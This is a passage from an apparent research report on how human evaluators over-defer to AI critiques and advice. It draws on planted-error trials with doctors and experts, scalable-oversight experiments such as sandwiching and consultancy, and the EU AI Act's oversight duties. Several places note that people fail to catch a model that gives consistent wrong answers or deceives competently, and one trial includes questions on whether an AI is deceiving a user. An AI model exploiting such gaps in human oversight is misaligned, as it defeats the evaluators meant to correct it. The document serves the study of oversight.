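where *m* is the number of relevant judgements per evaluator and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same evaluator. If each evaluator in an arm judges 10 outputs with wrong critiques and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The arm then needs 265 judgements from 27 evaluators, where the simple formula suggested 14. Doubling the workload to 20 outputs each raises the multiplier to 2.9, and the arm still needs 21 evaluators. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving the same people more work. The value of 0.1 is only an assumption, and a pilot would give a better one. A similar correction applies when several people judge the same output,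 since ten opinions of one program are not ten programs.

### Checks during ordinary work

A trial shows only how evaluators behave while it runs. Evaluators and critics both change, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that few studies track people's reliance over time, so a developer also needs some continuous checks.

Seeded items are outputs with known reference labels that the developer mixes into the normal queue. They reveal deference only if their critiques are wrong, because an evaluator who copies everything will pass every seeded item that the critic gets right. They cover only the kinds of flaw that the developer already knows about, and evaluators may come to recognise them. There are also too few of them to judge individual evaluators. If someone catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. Results from the whole team are much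 more informative.

In a blind second rating, another evaluator judges a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the critique or the first evaluator's label. If the assisted ratings match the critic much more often than the blind ones do, the critic is influencing them. In the batch of 1,000 answers, the assisted ratings matched the critic 87% of the time and the blind ones 74%. Without reference labels, the developer couldn't tell that two thirds of the extra agreement was an improvement. An expert can check this by judging the outputs on which the first evaluator agreed with the critic and the blind one didn't. This won't reveal flaws that neither evaluator noticed.

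Time per item is easy to record, and a sudden drop after evaluators start seeing critiques is worth investigating. But an evaluator may be fast because she is an expert, or slow because she spends all her time on the critic's claims and none on the rest of the output. Shi and colleagues found that even large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

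Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for people's decisions, as a critic does.

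These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by safety legislation.

A critic that helps a developer's own staff grade a chatbot's answers probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but one that helps people check AI-written assessments of job applicants could well fall inside them. Even there, the provision concerns only awareness, with no minimum correction rate and no mention of trials or planted errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a requirement to enable awareness is hard to enforce and leaves out design and working conditions as causes of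 the bias. A provider could plausibly comply with a clear warning and some training, although training had no effect on omission errors in Skitka's second flight experiment.

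## What experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice have mostly tested doctors, giving them false ratings or diagnoses and counting how many they accept. One recent experiment is much closer to work with AI critiques, because experts rated quality on a scale while reading an AI's scores and reasons.

### How much accuracy wrong advice costs

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of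 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

The gap between these uptake and correction rates overstates the harm, because right suggestions presumably helped too. The radiologists weren't just copying, since even the most experienced got nearly a fifth of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was right. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the 40 test images, their rates give an overall accuracy of about 71%, and copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. If only 10% had been wrong, the same rates would give 79%, and copying would give 90%.

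*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered ones, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

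That average covers all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 37 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the false advice was probably larger. But the comparison group had good advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than working alone.

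A pathology study found a lower figure, 7%, but it measures something different from these losses. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers used a working model and planted no errors. The model made substantial mistakes on about half of the images, partly because some came from collections unlike its training data. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side.

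The 560 judgements include all those where the AI was right, which made this error impossible. If the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, for example, the 38 errors would be 27% of the 140 judgements that experts made with wrong advice. Experts switched to the AI's side correctly 29 times, so their switches were wrong more often than right, even though their estimates came closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 errors may have nothing to do with the AI. An expert whose first estimate was 23% could easily say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and nobody repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

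### When the AI gets worse without warning

An AI that was reliable when people learned to trust it can deteriorate later. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each recording with the picture of a different one, as a further clue that the AI had malfunctioned.

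Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and classified the sound again. Researchers call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people override bad advice, but it didn't. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The gap between the groups could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published averages and spreads), so the trial doesn't establish that judging first makes people worse.

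Participants who judged first were about as accurate on their own in the last block as in the first, so they gave up some answers that they had gotten right. The 96% figure may be part of the reason. By the rule for disagreements, a physician who is 80% sure of her own classification and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should side with the AI, because it would have an 86% chance of being right. Her reasoning would be sound, but the 96% figure was out of date.

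Participants could have noticed that the AI had become less reliable from how often they disagreed with it. Someone who classifies 80% of recordings correctly would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, but with the AI in the last block on eight in ten. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Those who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were no less accurate, so they may have taken the disagreements as evidence that they were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect a failing system. A developer who records unaided judgements can detect one by counting disagreements across all evaluators.

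### Wrong scores with written reasons

Questions about heart sounds have right answers, but evaluators of AI outputs often have to judge quality on a scale. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested expert judgements of this kind. The paper's AI judge, also called EduPanel, is built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. It scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, pacing and visual design, and gives a written rationale for each score, much like a critique that ends in a verdict.

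Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten aspects, first without AI help. In a second round they saw the AI assistant EduPanel's score and rationale for each aspect, marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong and told them to check its scores rather than copy them. They did not know that Dong and colleagues had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, each by at least two points. The researchers discarded eight of the altered scores because the experts' own view was unclear or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That left 26 planted errors, 9 of over-praise and 17 of over-criticism.

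The experts agreed less with the planted errors, giving them an average agreement rating of 2.73, compared with 3.85 for unaltered scores within a point of the reference label. In a pair with one score of each kind, the planted error would get the lower rating about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But they disagreed outright (a rating of 1 or 2) with only 44% of the planted errors, and also with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught 51% of the over-praise and 40% of the over-criticism, but there were so few errors of each kind that this difference may be due to chance.

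The planted errors had little effect on the experts' own scores. Where the AI's score was false, experts revised 21% of their scores, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score and away from the reference label, which is roughly 11 of 312 judgements. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. The low revision rate on false scores is mostly good news, because an expert whose first score was right should keep it. Experts also revised only 17% of their scores where the AI's score was correct, which is more worrying because their unaided scores were off by 0.87 of a point on average and the AI could have helped more often.

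The EduPanel procedure may explain why so few experts were misled. Revising was optional, so an expert who did nothing kept her unaided score, and the experts had received a warning. In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first had to classify each recording again, and the researchers had told them that the AI was highly accurate. An evaluator who reads the critique before forming her own view has no earlier score to keep, so she may be more likely to be misled than either group.

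Oddly, the experts' revisions where the AI was right fell on only about 15 of its 80 correct scores. That means roughly nine in ten experts revised their rating on each of those, and nobody did on the other 65. Some rationales may have been unusually persuasive, or the experts may not have revised independently, since the paper mentions discussion among them.

On the 86 scores that Dong and colleagues left unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point after they saw the AI's version. But one researcher had set the reference labels after reading the AI's commentary. When the labels are based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the improvement is only 0.05 to 0.10 of a point. Some of that improvement may also come from practice, since no group rated the videos a second time without the AI.

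The experts also agreed with one another more in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the AI helped. But reading the same commentary can make experts' ratings more alike whether or not the commentary is right, as may have happened in the small peer-review trial.

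Experts would probably catch fewer of EduPanel's real errors than the 44% they caught in the experiment. Its genuine scores were within one point of the reference label 92% of the time, so its real errors were usually smaller than the planted ones, and experts were worst at catching small errors. The experiment also discarded errors that required outside knowledge, which evaluators are least able to find alone. In a video on meiosis, for example, the narrator puts DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If EduPanel had praised the video's accuracy, they would probably have agreed.

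The planted errors also differed in direction from EduPanel's real ones. About two thirds of them were too low, whereas EduPanel's real scores were too high on average, by 0.67 of a point on aspects that depend on the picture and by 0.24 on the others. When the researchers rebuilt EduPanel on a GPT model, its scores showed almost no leniency on average. Anyone who plants errors in a critic's advice therefore has to check whether that critic tends to score too high or too low, and check again after replacing the underlying model.

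### Experience, confidence and time pressure

Experience gives some protection against false advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's findings, some of which were false alarms. The table shows how often they rated scans with a false alarm as clear, alongside the mammogram results from Dratsch and colleagues.

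| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, no AI | Scans rated clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right or absent, so someone hiring evaluators couldn't have used those results to predict who would resist bad advice. Each brain-scan figure is based on only 30 judgements, so the most experienced readers' complete resistance to bad advice may not hold up in a larger study.

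Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathologists. The pathologists' average reliance on the AI's estimate was 0.51, measured with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The more experienced pathologists may also have ignored good advice, since this analysis didn't separate good advice from bad.

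In other studies experience made less difference. Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for work experience. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. In the older mammography trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed, the most able readers' performance on hard-to-detect cancers fell the most with computer-aided detection.

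Confidence is harder to interpret because advice changes it. Pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, and those who were more confident after seeing its estimate relied on it more. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI. People may feel surer because the AI agrees with them, or because they have just changed their answer to match its estimate, so high confidence in an assisted label is poor evidence that the evaluator checked it. Confidence recorded before each recommendation isn't reliable either, because earlier disagreements with the AI can lower it, as the heart-sound trial found.

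Time pressure made the pathology experts rely on the AI more. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round, and their reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They overturned 19 correct judgements in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out chance. A labelling quota differs from a countdown because evaluators can choose which items to rush, and they can save the most time on outputs where the critique looks complete.

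### Correcting an AI more than a person

An experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus* suggests that people can also correct an AI too much. According to Parker's (2026) news article *Humans Monitoring AI*, education experts reviewed suggested grades for the same student work. The researchers told one group that the suggestions came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader. When a suggested grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts who believed it came from an AI raised it more than those who believed it came from a human. Parker reports that the gap in grading was 22% larger under the AI label, but doesn't explain how the researchers calculated this or how many people took part.

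The two groups saw the same suggestions, so the label alone changed how much they corrected, and at least one group corrected by the wrong amount. The article gives no correct grades, so the experts who corrected more may have been more accurate. Overreliance is also possible, because people could overrule an AI more often than a human colleague and still accept too many of its errors. The medical experiments compared right and wrong advice from a supposed AI, but did not test the same advice presented as a human's.

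Critiques consist mostly of complaints, so evaluators who tend to soften an AI's severity would discount true flaws along with false ones. The EduPanel experts did not show this tendency. They disagreed slightly less often with over-criticism than with over-praise. But the study had no human comparison either, so the question remains open for critiques.

### Laboratory error rates and everyday labelling

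The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good critic's would be. The researchers falsified 30% of the suggestions for the 40 test mammograms, 28% of the EduPanel scores, and half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial and in the altered arm of the trial in Pakistan. Most of the heart-sound participants noticed nothing even when every recommendation was wrong, though so many errors might be expected to make people suspicious.

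A high error rate in an experiment also makes evaluators' objections look more useful than they would be in practice. In the EduPanel experiment, 59% of the experts' outright disagreements were with planted errors, and the rest were with correct scores. EduPanel's own serious errors were much rarer, as only 6 of the 86 unaltered scores (7%) were more than a point off. If the experts judged 1,000 scores with that error rate, catching 44% of the wrong ones and doubting 10% of the right ones, they would raise about 124 objections, of which 31 (25%) would be justified. A developer who saw so many mistaken objections might conclude that the evaluators were careless, although their judgement was no worse than in the experiment.

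Labelling work probably encourages more deference than these experiments did. The participants judged between 6 and 120 items, without a quota, and mostly in fields they had trained in. An evaluator may judge hundreds of outputs a week on subjects she knows less well. But she may also work with the same critic for months and learn its weak spots, which nobody could do in one or two sessions.

The low stakes of laboratory experiments matter less for studying people who evaluate AI output than for studying doctors. Radiologists may take more care when a real patient is waiting for the result, so an experiment could exaggerate how readily they accept bad advice in a hospital. People who label chatbot answers have no patient waiting, so they may be no more careful at work than volunteers in an experiment.

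The size of the losses in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another. Correct ratings of mammograms fell by 37 to 60 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong, whereas only about 4% of EduPanel judgements shifted towards a planted error. Differences in task, format or instructions could each account for much of that gap.

The planted errors were wrong verdicts, diagnoses or findings, all explicit claims that a careful person could have checked. None of the experiments separately measured the effect of advice that is accurate but omits the worst flaw. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, missing marks seemed to mislead readers more than misplaced ones.

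## What trials of assisted judging of AI outputs have found

Other trials have used models' real mistakes instead of planted ones. People judged language models' answers, usually with help from the same model, and researchers counted how often they corrected it. The baseline is the model's own score, which people could match by always deferring to it.

### People with an unreliable chatbot

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Their design, called sandwiching, uses a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to find the right answers with the model's help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts'.

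Researchers at Anthropic hired ten people and let them ask a chat model anything they liked. Five answered exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU test. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY test, with five minutes per question, which isn't enough time to read the story.

| Share of answers right | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
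| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who talked to the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tests, and their own unaided scores by 18 and 28 points.

The averages leave out two people, one from each group, who scored far above the others when working alone (84% and 89%) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded them because the design requires people who know less than the model. That is reasonable, but it means the trial can't show whether a weaker model lowers a strong evaluator's accuracy. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which professional labelers of AI outputs rarely do.

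On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model, and they went from slightly too cautious to slightly too sure. The researchers also pooled the four people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. The pooling formula treats the four people as independent, although all of them had talked to the same model.

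### Answering when they knew and deferring when they didn't

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had succeeded by questioning the model cleverly, for example by asking about each option separately or making it explain its reasoning. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts for the exam questions. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the original team repeated the trial with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

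The transcripts don't prove this. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the extra messages could reflect difficulty even if the questioning helped. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could explain the whole result. Participants working alone scored 57.2% on four-option questions. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 43%. If they had kept those answers and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they can't answer.

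The strategy gains less as models improve. The improvement over the model alone is

gain = share of questions the person knows × model's error rate on those questions

With the 2022 figures, the person knows the answers to 43% of the questions and the model gets 43% of those wrong, so the gain is about 18 points. If the model were right on 95% of the questions she knows, the gain would be only about 2 points. She would still catch none of its errors on the other 57%, because she accepts every answer there. A better model is also likely to learn common knowledge first, so a growing share of its remaining errors would be on questions she can't check from her own knowledge.

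The strategy can't explain the reading test, where participants hadn't read the story and so seldom knew the answer. The length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy there. Participants described a better method in their notes. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the story for a name it had mentioned, and then read that passage themselves, so they could check what the model had found without searching the whole story.

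### Talking to the model, then searching the web

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban that participants were unlikely to be able to answer on their own. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of their paper, describes both experiments in more detail.

In the first trial, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four, which means copying it would score 75%. Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. Before the conversation, half of them had also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This half scored 73%, not significantly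 different from 75%, while the other half scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in its responses or worked out the answer from information in them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that gives consistent wrong answers or deceives people competently.

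The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers who had already done a short version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, before making a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

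GPT-4 also wrote six research questions for half of the participants, to help them check its answer. This guidance is the part of these experiments most like a critic, and it didn't help. Participants who received it answered 73% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't. If each test question took 20 minutes, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total, yet they scored slightly lower than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

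The guidance may have been too weak to test the idea fairly, since a model that can't locate its own errors has little basis for directing someone else to them. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their explanations suggest why. One participant looked into all the suggested questions, found nothing against the AI's answer, and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since participants seemed to count support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion.

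Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should then be 81% sure (0.75 / 0.925). That increase is justified on average, even though it leaves her more confident in a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. Rising confidence therefore isn't enough to show bias. People were no more accurate than if they had copied the AI's answers, which is stronger evidence that their research wasn't working as a check.

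Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the two apart. The last 39 participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they too became surer of the AI's wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues also gave the task to ten people who did the research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had AI help, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But deference would produce this pattern, since people who mostly copy the same answers get similar scores.

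### Two suggested answers

Trials with models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have produced similar results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a trial with more than 420 people from Prolific and 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions in the main comparison, it was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority verdict of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time.

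The researchers gave people help only on the questions where the model was least confident, because developers would most want a person's view on those. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final test, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

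Most of the gain came from questions where the model was right. Accuracy on those rose by 17.4 points, compared with 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second increase could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by overruling wrong ones. The trial doesn't establish that help was less effective where the model was wrong, because the researchers report a separate test for each group and the groups are small. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggested answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

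The researchers also tried having the model divide a question into smaller ones and answer those it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. This worked well for questions with parts that people could answer separately, such as those that required several facts.

When a model divided the 17 questions about deception into smaller ones, none of the final answers were right, whereas unaided people had got 9 right by majority verdict. The model had split up the subject of each conversation, so a question about whether an AI was deceiving someone in a chat about gardening became several questions about gardening. Nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct the error.

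All participants were lay people, and the model outscored them by 19 points on average, so they had little knowledge to correct it with. Specialists might gain much more from the same help on the graduate-level science questions, where the majority vote of unaided participants was right only 44% of the time.

### Fewer corrections with help

The largest of these trials, by Shi and colleagues, used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. The 416 participants, again from Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements, and the researchers took the most common answer of three people as the group's verdict. Some groups saw up to three suggested answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence in each. Others worked through smaller questions prepared by Google's Gemini, which filled in the answers it was confident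 about.

| Share of group verdicts right | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, people unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| AI wrong, people assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| AI right, change with assistance | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| All questions, people unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, people assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Seeing Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed groups' overall accuracy, but it changed which questions they got wrong. Unaided groups corrected Sonnet on about 500 of the 1,370 questions it got wrong, while groups who saw its suggestions corrected about 280. The groups who saw suggestions also got about 190 more answers right on questions where Sonnet was right, which nearly offset the loss. A developer who already has the model's verdicts doesn't need people to repeat its right answers, so the 220 lost corrections matter more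 than the 190 extra agreements.

People with assistance also missed more dangerous plans. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of detailed dangerous plans as dangerous, compared with 81.2% for groups given suggested answers and 84.9% for those given the smaller questions. With suggested answers, people therefore approved nearly one in five of these plans, up from about one in ten. Assisted groups also correctly passed more of the safe plans. But only 11 people judged all the plans without help, so a few unusually careful participants could account for some of the difference.

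These comparisons can't establish causation because the researchers have no record of random assignment. On a set of factual questions that call for a web search, accuracy was 26.3 points lower when people saw Sonnet's suggestions. Sonnet made them without web search, and unaided people may well have looked the answers up. If so, the suggestions did harm mainly by persuading people not to search, but the researchers can't confirm this because they don't know who used the internet.

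Hiding the model's confidence and shuffling its suggestions didn't make people choose independently. On a set of questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, participants who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Participants couldn't see which answer the model ranked highest, so probably either its explanation for that answer was more convincing or the model was making a mistake that people also find natural.

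People had little left to decide on the smaller questions. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, including all of them in 86.5% of sessions. The method was supposed to give participants the parts that the model found hard, but they were mostly reviewing its answers, which they could edit.

Unaided human judgements were still useful. Shi and colleagues found that the two models' errors were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). Always choosing correctly between the people's judgement and Sonnet's would have given an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

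The researchers tried to get that benefit by choosing automatically between the person's answer and the model's, testing 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and kind of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. People who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions were also more confident, so the rules chose their answers more often, even though these people had become less likely to correct the model.

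### The consultancy baseline

Some researchers hope that evaluators can judge better if two AIs argue for opposite answers, a method called debate. To test this, they need to compare debate with something simpler. Recchia and colleagues describe the usual comparison, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as *consultancy*. One expert, either a person or an AI, argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half of the time.

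This design yields as many wrong arguments as right ones, which makes it efficient for studying deference. It also makes simple deference look worse than it would be in real use, as did the hotel-review test by Schemmer and colleagues. For example, if an AI is right 75% of the time when it chooses its own side, a judge who simply accepted its answers would outscore one whose score debate had raised from 50% to 70%. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. When half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a more persuasive AI has to have that effect unless judges can tell which consultants are wrong.

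A stricter comparison is *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it would choose itself. The participants who read GPT-4's answers without research guidance were doing open consultancy. When their paper appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of supervising a stronger AI had beaten open consultancy.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer than those who hadn't read the arguments. This is encouraging for critiques, because an argument for the other answer is in effect a critique of the model's. Someone who began at 50% would on average have ended at about 74% confidence in the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. Participants who read the arguments also got more questions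 right when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Participants who read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities, which the researchers attributed to participants' lower confidence in a model that was usually right.

None of these trials gave people a list of flaws from a separate critic. In most of them, deferring meant accepting the policy's answer, but a critic that flags a flaw pushes the evaluator away from accepting that answer. The trials are much more similar to cases where the critic approves a bad output. In the payments example, the critic that wrote "minor issues, 5 out of 7" was in effect a consultant arguing for the code, and the evaluator saw no argument against the code based on its most important flaw, the mixed-up years.

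## How a critique narrows what the evaluator looks for

Most of the errors described so far began with wrong advice, but a critique can also make an evaluator miss a flaw when every item in it is true. Suppose the critic of the payments function had written only that the code crashes when a month has no payments. The evaluator checks the whole critique by confirming the crash, takes off a couple of points and submits her score, without noticing that the function also mixes up years.

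### From a true list to a missed flaw

The critique first changes what she checks. Without it, she would probably start from the user's request and ask whether the code does what he wanted. Instead, she starts from the division by zero that the critique points out, because a specific claim is the easiest thing to act on.

Once she has confirmed the crash, she may feel that she has done her job and stop searching. That is reasonable if she only has to pass or fail the code, since the crash may be enough to fail it, but not if she has to score it out of 7, because a wrong average is a much worse flaw than a crash. The crash is also a reason to keep searching, as code with one careless mistake is more likely than other code to contain another.

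The evaluator then treats the lines that the critique doesn't mention as checked. People are bad at keeping track of what they have examined. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than guessing. An evaluator who has jumped back and forth between the critique and the code may believe that she has read all of the code.

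Finally, the order of the items and their severity labels give her a scale for judging flaws. If the crash is listed first and labeled "major", she may treat it as the standard for a major flaw and base her score on how bad the crash is.

Checking every claim carefully does nothing to prevent this narrowing, which would remain even if the critic never made a false claim.

### Searching images with computer marks

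Psychologists have studied narrowed search mostly with images, because they can control exactly what there is to find. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eye movements of 47 untrained people in two experiments as they looked for a letter T among Ls. Participants missed a larger share of the targets that the computer hadn't marked than of those it had. We can only tell whether the marks narrowed their search by comparing them with people who see no marks, as in the four-arm trial of critiques.

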